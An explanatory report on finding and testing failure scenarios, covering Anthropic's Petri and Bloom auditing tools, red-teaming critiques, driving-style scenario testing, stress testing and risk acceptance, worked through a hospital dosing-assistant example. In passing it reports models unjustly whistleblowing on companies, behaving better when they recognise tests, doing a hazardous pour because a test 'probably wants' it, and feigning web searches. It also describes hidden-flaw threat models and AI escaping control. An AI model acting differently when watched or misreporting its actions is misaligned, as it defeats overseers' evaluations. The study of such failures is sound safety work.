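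Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as the auditor, which produced 555 transcripts for each model under test, and the same five models judged every transcript. Using Petri, researchers took about 15 minutes to rebuild an experiment on how much models rely on their written reasoning. The original had taken them more than an afternoon to build.

In some transcripts, a model playing an employee tried to report its company's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then wrote more seeds to find out why, including some in which the company had done nothing wrong. Models sometimes tried to report the company anyway, even when its secret was that it discharged clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following the conventions of a story. Exploration led to a more precise scenario here, though the behaviour wasn't entirely new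 to Anthropic, which had looked for it in earlier work with OpenAI.

Petri still depends heavily on the people who write its seeds. In October 2025, Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations on a seed but poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which added 70 seeds to make 181, reports that the researchers spend most of their time thinking up possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The automated method therefore begins much as a premortem does and has the same weakness, because an auditor may stumble on a failure that nobody imagined but won't look for one deliberately.

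The choice of seeds also affects the scores. Suppose 10 of the 111 original seeds could tempt a model to lie, and it lies in half of those 10. Its average over all the seeds is 5/111, or 4.5%. If the 70 new seeds never tempt it to lie, its average falls to 5/181, or 2.8%, without any change in the model. Anthropic therefore advises people to use the scores to compare models, not to measure how often a model misbehaves. Even comparisons can depend on the judge. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as better behaved than the other judges did, which is one reason Anthropic averaged the results from several judges.

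Once researchers know which behaviour worries them, they can measure it with Bloom, a companion tool. The researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool generates many situations that might bring it out, runs them and reports how often it occurs. To test the tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025, *Bloom*) gave models hidden instructions to adopt ten odd habits, one at a time, and compared them with the ordinary versions. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as much as the altered one. The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, although the researchers had refined their instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

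Planting a known fault is a sensible way to check a detector, but these tests concern behaviour that someone had already named, so they don't establish how well either tool would find something unnamed. Results also vary with the model that runs the conversations. For one planted habit, most models produced a gap of about six points on a ten-point scale between the altered and ordinary versions, while GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. A researcher using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered version barely had the habit.

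By default, Petri's auditor invents a new environment for each run, so two runs of the same scenario may differ in ways that affect the result, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out. Models that recognise a test may also behave better than usual.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company transferred the tool to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. The new version incorporates Bloom. Independent ownership should make people trust the results more, but a company that runs the tool on its own model can still choose the seeds. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

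### Testing the model and missing the system

Research published in 2025 by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University found two main deficiencies in red-teaming of generative AI, compared with conventional security work. Testers attack the model rather than the system around it, and they don't connect their attacks to real harm. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), who work at the institute, summarise this research in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*.

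In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming to show how separate the two fields are. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage, in which testers agree on goals and rules, or a search of the whole system for weak points. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue that red-teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in models.

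In one case, Microsoft's testers examined an AI product that processed videos and found a flaw that testing the model would not have revealed. The product relied on outdated ordinary software, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources.

Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, because researchers write about what is new and may leave out preparatory work they did. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from harms and attacking complete systems, as the critics want. They are describing their own team's work, but the video case suggests that at least one large company does some of this.

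Some people also argue for keeping AI red-teaming separate from computer security. They say AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own rules and its own centres for reporting flaws, and that computer security procedures would hold it back while it is changing so fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that an attacker will go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI, and that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. This seems right for attacks on products but less convincing for a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal user, where there is no attacker and a psychologist would be more useful than a hacker. Sinha and colleagues accept that red teams will need such specialists.

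Another complaint is that companies use "red-teaming" to describe very different exercises. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and recent industry cases and found that it remained unclear what AI red-teaming meant or what role it could play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it well in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They propose a set of questions to guide future exercises. Without details of the exercise, a customer who hears that a company has "red-teamed" its model can't tell whether ten specialists spent three months on it or one person spent an afternoon.

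The hardest problem is that nobody can measure how much a red team has covered. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* uses the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Testers with lockpicks can try the doors, but they may find it harder to talk their way in, because the lockpicks could make staff suspicious. If the testers find nothing, the bank may be secure, or it may have given them the wrong tools. Microsoft recommends that red teams add the seven new categories to a matrix of things to cover. That helps a team avoid forgetting a category, but a tick doesn't show whether the team made one attempt or a thousand. A team could secretly plant ten faults and count how many the testers find, as Gupta and colleagues did with odd habits, but the result would apply only to faults like those ten.

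### A wargame based on STPA

Walsh and colleagues tried to connect red-teaming to real harm by combining a wargame with STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that treats attacks as a possible cause of unsafe commands. Their imaginary system was a swarm of drones guarding a military base, with an AI agent that let one person supervise the whole swarm. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team with limited knowledge of the design used a modified version of STPA-Sec to plan attacks.

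Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team put deaths and injuries first, while the red team put the loss of sensitive information first. The red team also listed a hazard that the blue team missed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the blue team's system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%), and 10 were at least partly successful when the teams compared attacks and defences on paper. The blue team already had a countermeasure that would defeat one attack, but had none for another. The teams couldn't settle the outcome of a third by discussion and concluded that somebody would have to test it. The exercise produced a short list of tests worth running, each connected to a loss.

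This is a good answer to the complaint that red teams ignore the system and real harm, since the red team had to start from losses and consider all the controllers. It also lets some red-teaming begin before anything runs. But it only partly answers the complaint about coverage. Even if the 21 attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the share that the blue team had failed to anticipate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Walsh and colleagues also had no second red team that worked without STPA, so they can't tell how much the method contributed.

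The hospital could run its own small exercise on a copy of the dosing assistant, with invented patients and no connection to the wards. The testers would start from the loss they most want to avoid, harm from a wrong dose, and imitate a hurried nurse, a doctor who changes the drug halfway through a request, and a patient who overstates their usual painkiller dose on the admission form. They would try each awkward note about 150 times and have a pharmacist from another hospital grade the proposals. They would also mix wrong proposals into a practice queue and count how many the hospital's own pharmacists approve, because approval was the weakest step in Microsoft's tests. If the assistant takes the sister's dose in 6 of 150 attempts, that confirms a scenario the hospital already had. If it also sometimes keeps the old drug's dose after the doctor switches to a new one, which nobody had listed,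 the hospital would add this to the scenarios under its first hazard, an open order for a dose outside the patient's safe range. It would then check what else the assistant might carry over, such as the previous patient's weight.

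## Turning scenarios into simulations and tests

Human testers can improvise from a scenario such as "the alert comes too late", but a computer can't run it until someone decides how late the alert is, when the nurse gives the dose and what counts as harm. Engineers who develop automated cars have to make many such decisions, because they want to try far more situations than they could drive through.

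### From words to numbers

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, write each scenario at three levels of detail. Their example is a car following a truck round a bend on a motorway. The functional scenario describes this in words that experts can discuss during a hazard analysis. The logical scenario replaces the words with ranges for variables such as the lane width, the radius of the bend and the position of each vehicle. It can also set conditions, such as the truck being in front. The concrete scenario has a single value for every variable, so a simulator can run it. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

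The hospital could do the same with the kidney alert that the pharmacist saw too late. In words, the scenario is that a new test makes an approved dose unsafe, and the nurse gives the dose before the pharmacist stops it. (The pharmacist now has a button for stopping orders.) For this to happen, the patient's kidneys have to worsen, the laboratory has to report it after the approval, and the nurse has to give the dose before the pharmacist opens the page with the alert. Each step gives the team something to vary:

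| Variable | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in kidney function since the last test | 0 to 80% | 50% |
| Time from approval to the new result | 0 to 180 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time from approval to the nurse giving the dose | 10 to 240 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Time from the new result to the pharmacist opening the page | 1 to 180 minutes | 100 minutes |

The times in the last column come from the original case. The team also needs to require that the result arrives before the nurse gives the dose, since otherwise no alert could have helped.

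The hospital can base the ranges on its own records but should extend them, because future delays could be longer than any on record. It should also check which variables change together. On a busy day, the pharmacist may open the page late and the nurse may also give doses late. A simulator that draws the two delays independently will get the number of unsafe doses wrong.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a concrete scenario with criteria for passing and failing, a definition it takes from an early version of the car standard ISO 21448. If the hospital's criterion is that the alert appears within a minute, the run in the table passes even though the patient gets an overdose. A better criterion is that the nurse gives no dose above the safe limit for the patient's current kidney function. The hospital should also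 count the safe doses that the pharmacist stops, because a system that blocked every order would also meet this criterion.

AI developers sometimes have to correct their criteria after running a test. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways.

The number of runs depends on what the team wants to learn. If nothing in the simulator is random, one run of each concrete scenario is enough, but there may be very many scenarios. Ten values for each of the four variables make 10,000 combinations, and two more variables would make a million. Menzel and colleagues describe a way to choose fewer scenarios by grouping values that should produce similar behavior, then testing representative values from each group and values at the boundaries. For example, the hospital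 would simulate the pharmacist opening the page one minute before the nurse gives the dose and one minute after. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that this approach includes no way to determine how much coverage is enough.

A language model adds two difficulties. Its answers vary, so the team has to repeat each concrete scenario, as Microsoft's red team did with its probes. Text also has no natural range of values to test. The hospital could vary the note about the sister's dose by changing the relative, the tense and the distance between the name and the number, but doctors will still write notes that fit none of these patterns.

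### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, which covers cars that cause danger without any part breaking, sorts scenarios into four areas. They depend on whether the engineers know about a scenario and whether it is hazardous. The dosing assistant has examples of each:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A nurse enters a weight in kilograms | A nurse enters a weight in pounds |
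| **Unknown** | A strange note that nobody has tried, which the assistant would read correctly | A discharge letter in Polish, before anyone thought of translation |

The engineers try to make both hazardous areas small enough to accept. They reduce the known area by changing the design or restricting how people use it. They reduce the unknown area by finding the scenarios in it, which makes the list of known hazards longer. The longer list means only that the team has learned more about the product, though a manager who sees the list double in a month may think the product has become more dangerous.

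The hospital can estimate how often unlisted failures occur, even though nobody can count the unknown scenarios. It could finalize its list of failures and then run 3,000 new cases drawn at random from ordinary use. If no unlisted failure appears, the hospital can use the rule of three to estimate that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,000 per case. At 500 proposals a day, that could still mean one unlisted failure every two days. The estimate applies only while the hospital keeps using the assistant in the same way.

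### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

With random sampling, the simulator draws each situation as often as it occurs in ordinary use, so most runs are uneventful. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often and then corrects for having done so. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, gives the correction as a weight, P(s)/Q(s). P(s) is the probability of situation s in ordinary use, and Q(s) is its probability in the simulation. With n runs, the estimate is

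failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(s)/Q(s) over all the runs that fail

Suppose that a patient's kidney function falls sharply before 1 dose in 1,000, and that 1 in 20 of these patients then gets an unsafe dose. The failure rate is 1 in 20,000 doses. If the hospital simulates 10,000 ordinary doses, it will see about ten sharp falls and have a 61% chance of seeing no unsafe dose.

Now suppose the hospital makes kidney function fall sharply in half of the runs. It will see about 5,000 sharp falls and 250 unsafe doses. Each unsafe dose gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

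250 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005

This is the correct answer, 1 in 20,000, with a typical error of about 6%. Random sampling would need about five million runs to be as accurate.

The estimate depends on P, which the hospital has to get from another source. If kidney function really falls sharply before 1 dose in 300, the true rate is 1 in 6,000, and more runs with the wrong P won't correct the estimate. If Q covered only patients whose kidneys had worsened, the hospital would miss every unsafe dose given to anyone else. For this reason, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the certification company DNV, recommends drawing some of the runs from ordinary conditions.

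DNV's method also includes a way to choose Q when nobody knows where the failures are. The team updates a simple statistical model after each test and runs the next test near the boundary it predicts between safe and unsafe conditions. The team then samples heavily from the dangerous region, applies the weights and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. In one trial with a car's cruise control, the failures were concentrated in a small region at the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had classed as safe.

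Dietterich describes a similar search on a system that detects runways. Of the situations the search chose, 57.2% fell in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6% of random ones, an increase of about 95 times. The overall failure rate estimated from the search was 0.58%, close to the rate found by random sampling.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system could fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formally defines the problem as finding the most probable of all the simulation paths that end in failure.

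A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. It gains points if the run ends in failure, and otherwise loses points according to how far the run was from failing. Each step also adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, so the program loses more points for less probable events. Three events that each have a 1 in 10 chance lower the score less than one event with a 1 in 10,000 chance, so a failure reached through the three events scores higher. Without this penalty, the search would return mostly useless results, since almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment.

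*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A near collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft and 2,000 simulated flights for each starting position, the search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 starting positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights for each, it found one in 25 of 100. Random sampling found none on the two-aircraft problem when given the same computing time.

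The program was trying to cause near collisions, so the 18% isn't an accident rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 across about six million simulated encounters.

The search found combinations that would be hard to think of by reasoning alone. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so one began its climb from below the other. In another, three aircraft all received the same instruction to climb and stayed at the same altitude as one another. The search confirmed this second problem, which the developers already knew about.

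Lee and colleagues' simulator also limited what the search could find. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not produce a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. The simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots get about nearby traffic. That warning makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer than they were in the simulation, so leaving it out made the system look worse than it was.

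The hospital would face the same limit. If its simulator included shift changes, a search might find that the most likely path to an unsafe dose is one nobody had listed. A test result arrives ten minutes before the pharmacists change shifts, and the outgoing pharmacist leaves the alert for the next one, who starts with the new proposals on the first page. But if the simulator left out printed order lists, the search could not find a case where a nurse gives a dose from an old printout.

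Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to find unavoidable accidents and repeat the same types. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Detailed simulators also require a lot of computation. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduced the computation needed by finding failures in a crude simulator first and using them to guide the search in a detailed one.

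### From a threat model to an evaluation

For the most capable AI models, the written scenario is usually a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and how the AI model would contribute. Suppose an AI company worries that its coding agent could hide a flaw in a security program, that a reviewer could approve the code, and that the company could then install it. The company can test three parts of this story:

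- It can ask the agent to write a hidden flaw and count how many get past reviewers. This is a capability evaluation.
- It can give the agent ordinary work in which a hidden flaw would help it reach some goal, without asking for one, and count how often it writes one anyway. This is a behaviour evaluation.
- It can plant flaws itself and count how many the reviewers and monitoring software catch.

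If the agent can't get a flaw past reviewers even when it tries, the scenario can't continue past that step, and the company needs less evidence about the agent's behaviour. If it can, the company has to rely on the other two results.

Anthropic (2026) organises part of its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 around threats of this kind: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misalignment. It concludes that the model is no more capable than the company's most advanced one, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remains low with current safeguards. Because the conclusion about capability is a comparison, any failure scenario the company missed for Mythos Preview could also be missing for Opus 4.8.

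According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a developer can infer a model's behaviour in use from a test only if the test has enough cases to tell a real difference from chance, the inputs are like those in real use, and there is a reason to think that good results extend beyond the cases tested. More runs help only with the first condition. If the model can tell that it is being tested, the other two are in doubt.

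### Models that recognise a test

AI developers have seen this problem since at least 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test. For a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from three extreme scenarios that included blackmail and attempted murder. The company explained that the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so it didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

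Models can now distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Ordinary test formats may be even easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each type of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

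A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or act on that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Evidence is mixed on how a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to handle safely. In one case, a model concluded that it was in a test, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead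 with a hazardous pour. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it expects no real consequences.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of test cases, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.02%. If it mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, its failure rate in use will be 1.9%, which is 95 times as high. Running more test cases would make the 0.02% estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate.

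Developers often look for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute that shows why this can mislead. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk.

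Researchers could instead try to use a model's internal activity to detect whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. But a classifier might rely on differences between prompts that the model itself doesn't use. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity. This result may not apply to suspicion of safety tests, though, because their model reacted mainly to exam questions. With instructions that reminded it of its special training, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice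 exam but only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests.

A more modest check is to compare how often a model mentions tests during an evaluation and in ordinary use, as the developers of a model called Beam did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for everything except attempts to get round the model's restrictions. It also cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

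### The gap between simulation and use

Testers can avoid obvious test formats by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in these simulations about as often as in real use. As in Hibbard's proposal, testers don't need to have a failure in mind first. When the researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 after its release, they found a failure they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

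The simulations also predicted how often each type of failure would occur in use. When a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each failure would be as common as before.

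Williams and colleagues made their largest error on calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they estimate that without those differences no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

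Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. A developer can't safely run an untested agent on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model invent the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose wrongly in 49.5% of pairs, which is no better than chance. This result is encouraging, but the judge and the simulating model were both versions of GPT-5.4 and may have missed the same differences.

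The hospital's silent trial uses real patients and real notes, so the assistant has few cues that it is being tested. But the pharmacists never see the assistant's proposals, so the trial can't show whether they will come to rely on its explanations. The hospital can test that only in the red team's practice queue, where pharmacists know they are in an exercise and will probably check more carefully than usual.

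### Revising the list

If a test reproduces a scenario, the hospital can mark it as confirmed and record the values at which it occurred. If 10,000 runs fail to reproduce it, the hospital should still keep it on the list for now, because the team may have assumed that the pharmacist always opens the page within 30 minutes, or left out the step at which things go wrong. The hospital should also note the ranges it tested, so that someone can reopen the question if it later cuts its pharmacy staff.

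The team has to decide where to put a failure that nobody had listed. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers extract concrete scenarios from recordings of real drives and assign each to an existing logical scenario, or create a new logical scenario if none fits. If a pharmacist in the silent trial takes four hours to open the page, the hospital only has to widen the range for that delay. It needs a new scenario if a nurse gives a dose from an old printout after the pharmacist has stopped the order, along with a new variable for the age of the printout.

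Developers can also use the failures they find to retrain a model. Dietterich describes an experiment in which researchers altered the paths of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make a driving system crash. Collisions rose by 376%, and retraining on the altered cases brought the collision rate down to 17.7%. If the dosing assistant's supplier retrains it on the awkward notes from the hospital's tests, the hospital needs to write new notes for the next test. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the assistant has learned to recognise a relative's dose or has only learned those notes.

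## When a scenario should lead to redesign

If tests confirm that the assistant sometimes takes a relative's dose from a note, the hospital has several options besides retraining. It could redesign the system so that doctors enter each patient's current doses in a separate field and the model never reads the notes. It could keep the design and add a safeguard, such as a simple program that blocks any proposed dose outside the drug's usual range. It could restrict the assistant to drugs for which a wrong dose does little harm. It could also run more tests, accept the risk, or give up on the assistant.

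More testing doesn't by itself make any patient safer. If the assistant stays in use during the tests, the hospital has accepted the risk for that period, even if nobody has said so. A manager who doesn't want to accept it can combine testing with another response, such as switching the assistant off for the riskiest drugs until the results are in.

### Designing the hazard out

Engineers call the five-step ranking of remedies in the Department of Defense standard, MIL-STD-882E, the order of precedence. For a child's weight entered in pounds, the steps might look like this:

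| Step | Remedy | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | The record takes weights only from connected kilogram scales | A ward gets round the system because its scale is broken |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | The weight field requires a unit and converts pounds | A nurse selects the wrong unit |
| Add a protective device | A program blocks doses that are too high for the child's age | The child is old enough for the dose to look normal |
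| Add a warning | The screen flags an unusual weight | The pharmacist has seen too many false alarms and dismisses it |
| Use procedures and training | A poster tells nurses to convert pounds | A nurse is in a hurry, or started last week |

The remedies lower down the table rely more on people doing the right thing at the right moment. Connected scales work the same way at any hour, but a poster helps only if a nurse remembers it. A protective device depends on people too, because it needs maintenance and staff may switch it off if it gets in their way.

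The older *MIL-STD-882C* had only four steps, starting with "design for minimum risk". The current version separates removing a hazard from reducing its risk. This matters because a team that has only reduced a risk has to keep checking that its estimate still holds, for example when the hospital hires new nurses.

The order ranks remedies by effectiveness, so it doesn't determine how much a team should spend. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, the goal is always to eliminate the hazard if possible. If not, the team should reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The connected scales could also worsen the hospital's other hazard, delayed treatment, if they broke down and nobody could enter a weight by hand.

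Remedies from the bottom of the list are usually the quickest, so a hospital can reasonably put up the poster first and then order the scales. But the poster may make the problem seem less urgent, and the hospital may never buy the scales.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk usually remains after a redesign, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Accepting the risk is seventh in the Department of Defense's list of eight elements of system safety, after the team has reduced the risk and verified the reduction. The higher the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

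The team rates each risk on a matrix of severity against probability. A mishap that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and it counts as a high risk at the three most likely levels of probability and as a serious risk at the next level, "remote". According to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, teams should generally express probability in figures rather than words when suitable data exist.

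Matrices are easy to use but can mislead, partly because each cell covers such a wide range of probabilities. In the standard's suggested figures, "remote" runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. A 1 in 900,000 chance of a death is therefore rated serious, while a 1 in 1,100 chance of a severe injury, one severity class lower, is rated only medium. If ten such injuries are as bad as one death, the "medium" risk has about 80 times the expected harm of the "serious" one.

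A team can also lower a risk rating by dividing up the problem. Suppose a fatal overdose has a 1 in 200 chance, which makes it a high risk. If the team rates its ten equally likely causes separately, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance and counts only as serious. A less senior official could then accept all ten, although the danger to patients has not changed. The hospital can avoid this by rating the overdose as a whole. It should also record where each probability came from, because a guess and a measurement look the same in a matrix.

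British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, an employer has been able to refuse a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a precaution costs $200,000 and prevents harm worth $150,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require the employer to adopt it.

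The law sets no fixed ratio for "grossly disproportionate", so people can disagree about borderline cases. Employers can often avoid the calculation by following established good practice, but there is much less of it for a language model that proposes doses than for a boiler. ALARP still has the advantage that the hospital must justify rejecting a precaution rather than adopting one.

### A break-even calculation

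Before a scenario has been confirmed, the hospital has to weigh the cost of a redesign it may not need against the cost of finding out too late. Let R be the cost of redesigning now, and q the probability that the scenario is real. If the hospital waits and the scenario is real, it will suffer harm worth H before it discovers the problem, then pay k times R for a late redesign. Waiting therefore costs q(kR + H) on average, and redesigning now is better when

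q(kR + H) > R, or q > R ÷ (kR + H)

With R = 1, k = 10 and H = 10, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The hospital should redesign if the scenario has more than a 5% chance of being right, even if the hospital thinks it is probably wrong.

The evidence that late changes cost ten times as much is weak, but the threshold doesn't depend heavily on it. If a late redesign costs the same as an early one (k = 1), the threshold rises only to 1/11, or about 9%. If there were also no harm (H = 0), it would be 100%, since the hospital could wait and fix the problem at the same price. For a medical system, H usually matters more than k.

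The hospital might also be able to run a test first. Suppose q is 0.2. Redesigning now costs 1, and waiting costs 0.2 × 20, or 4, on average. If a conclusive test costs T, the hospital pays T plus a 20% chance of a redesign that costs 1:

T + 0.2 < 1, so T < 0.8

Testing first is therefore better than redesigning immediately if the test costs less than 0.8. If waiting for the results would double the cost of the redesign, the limit would fall to 0.6.

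Few tests are conclusive. If the test misses a share m of real failures and the hospital relies on a clean result, the average cost, excluding the test itself, is 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2m × 20, or 0.2 + 3.8m. This is more than 1, the cost of redesigning straight away, if m is above about 21%, so even a free test that misses a quarter of real failures would be a worse choice than redesigning.

The calculation assumes that the redesign completely removes the problem and creates no new one. It also assumes that the hospital can measure harm to patients in the same units as its programmers' time, and that the hospital cares only about average results. These assumptions are reasonable for a delay that annoys doctors but much less so for a child's death.

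A large value of H doesn't fully capture irreversible harm. After an ordinary failure, the hospital pays for the damage, fixes the system and continues, but a failure that destroys an organisation or kills a large number of people may leave nobody able to carry out the late redesign. Averages are also a poor guide to losses that can't be made up later. If a team sets H at a million, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and nobody can estimate q that precisely.

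Even for ordinary failures, q may be little more than a guess. If one pharmacist puts it at 1% and another at 20%, the average cost of waiting is 0.2 by the first estimate and 4 by the second, so they'll reach opposite decisions. A test is most valuable in cases like this. In the example, a conclusive test is worth the most, up to 0.95, when q is at the 5% threshold.

The calculation can also go wrong when a team applies it to one scenario at a time. Suppose the hospital has 30 independent scenarios, each with a 3% chance of being real. The expected cost of waiting is 0.6 for each, so the hospital would leave all 30 alone. But there is a 60% chance that at least one is real, and the total expected cost of waiting is 18. Separate redesigns would cost 30, which is more than waiting. A single change that removes all 30 scenarios, such as no longer letting the model read free-text notes, might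 cost 5 and would clearly be worthwhile.

### Catastrophes without a probability

Suppose an AI company can describe how its next model might escape control and cause mass deaths, but nobody can say whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Some people would argue that the company should change the design or stop, because it can't learn from this kind of mistake. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is a precedent. It constrains the design without requiring a probability estimate.

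OpenAI has endorsed a version of this argument. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Under that rule, uncertainty about the safeguards would be a reason to wait.

The opposing argument is that anyone can invent a catastrophe. A company that redesigned its model for every frightening story would never finish, since each new design would inspire new ones. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better drug.

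Catastrophe could also follow if a careful company stops development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Nobody can calculate the probability of that either, so a rule against any choice that carries an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe would forbid both continuing and stopping.

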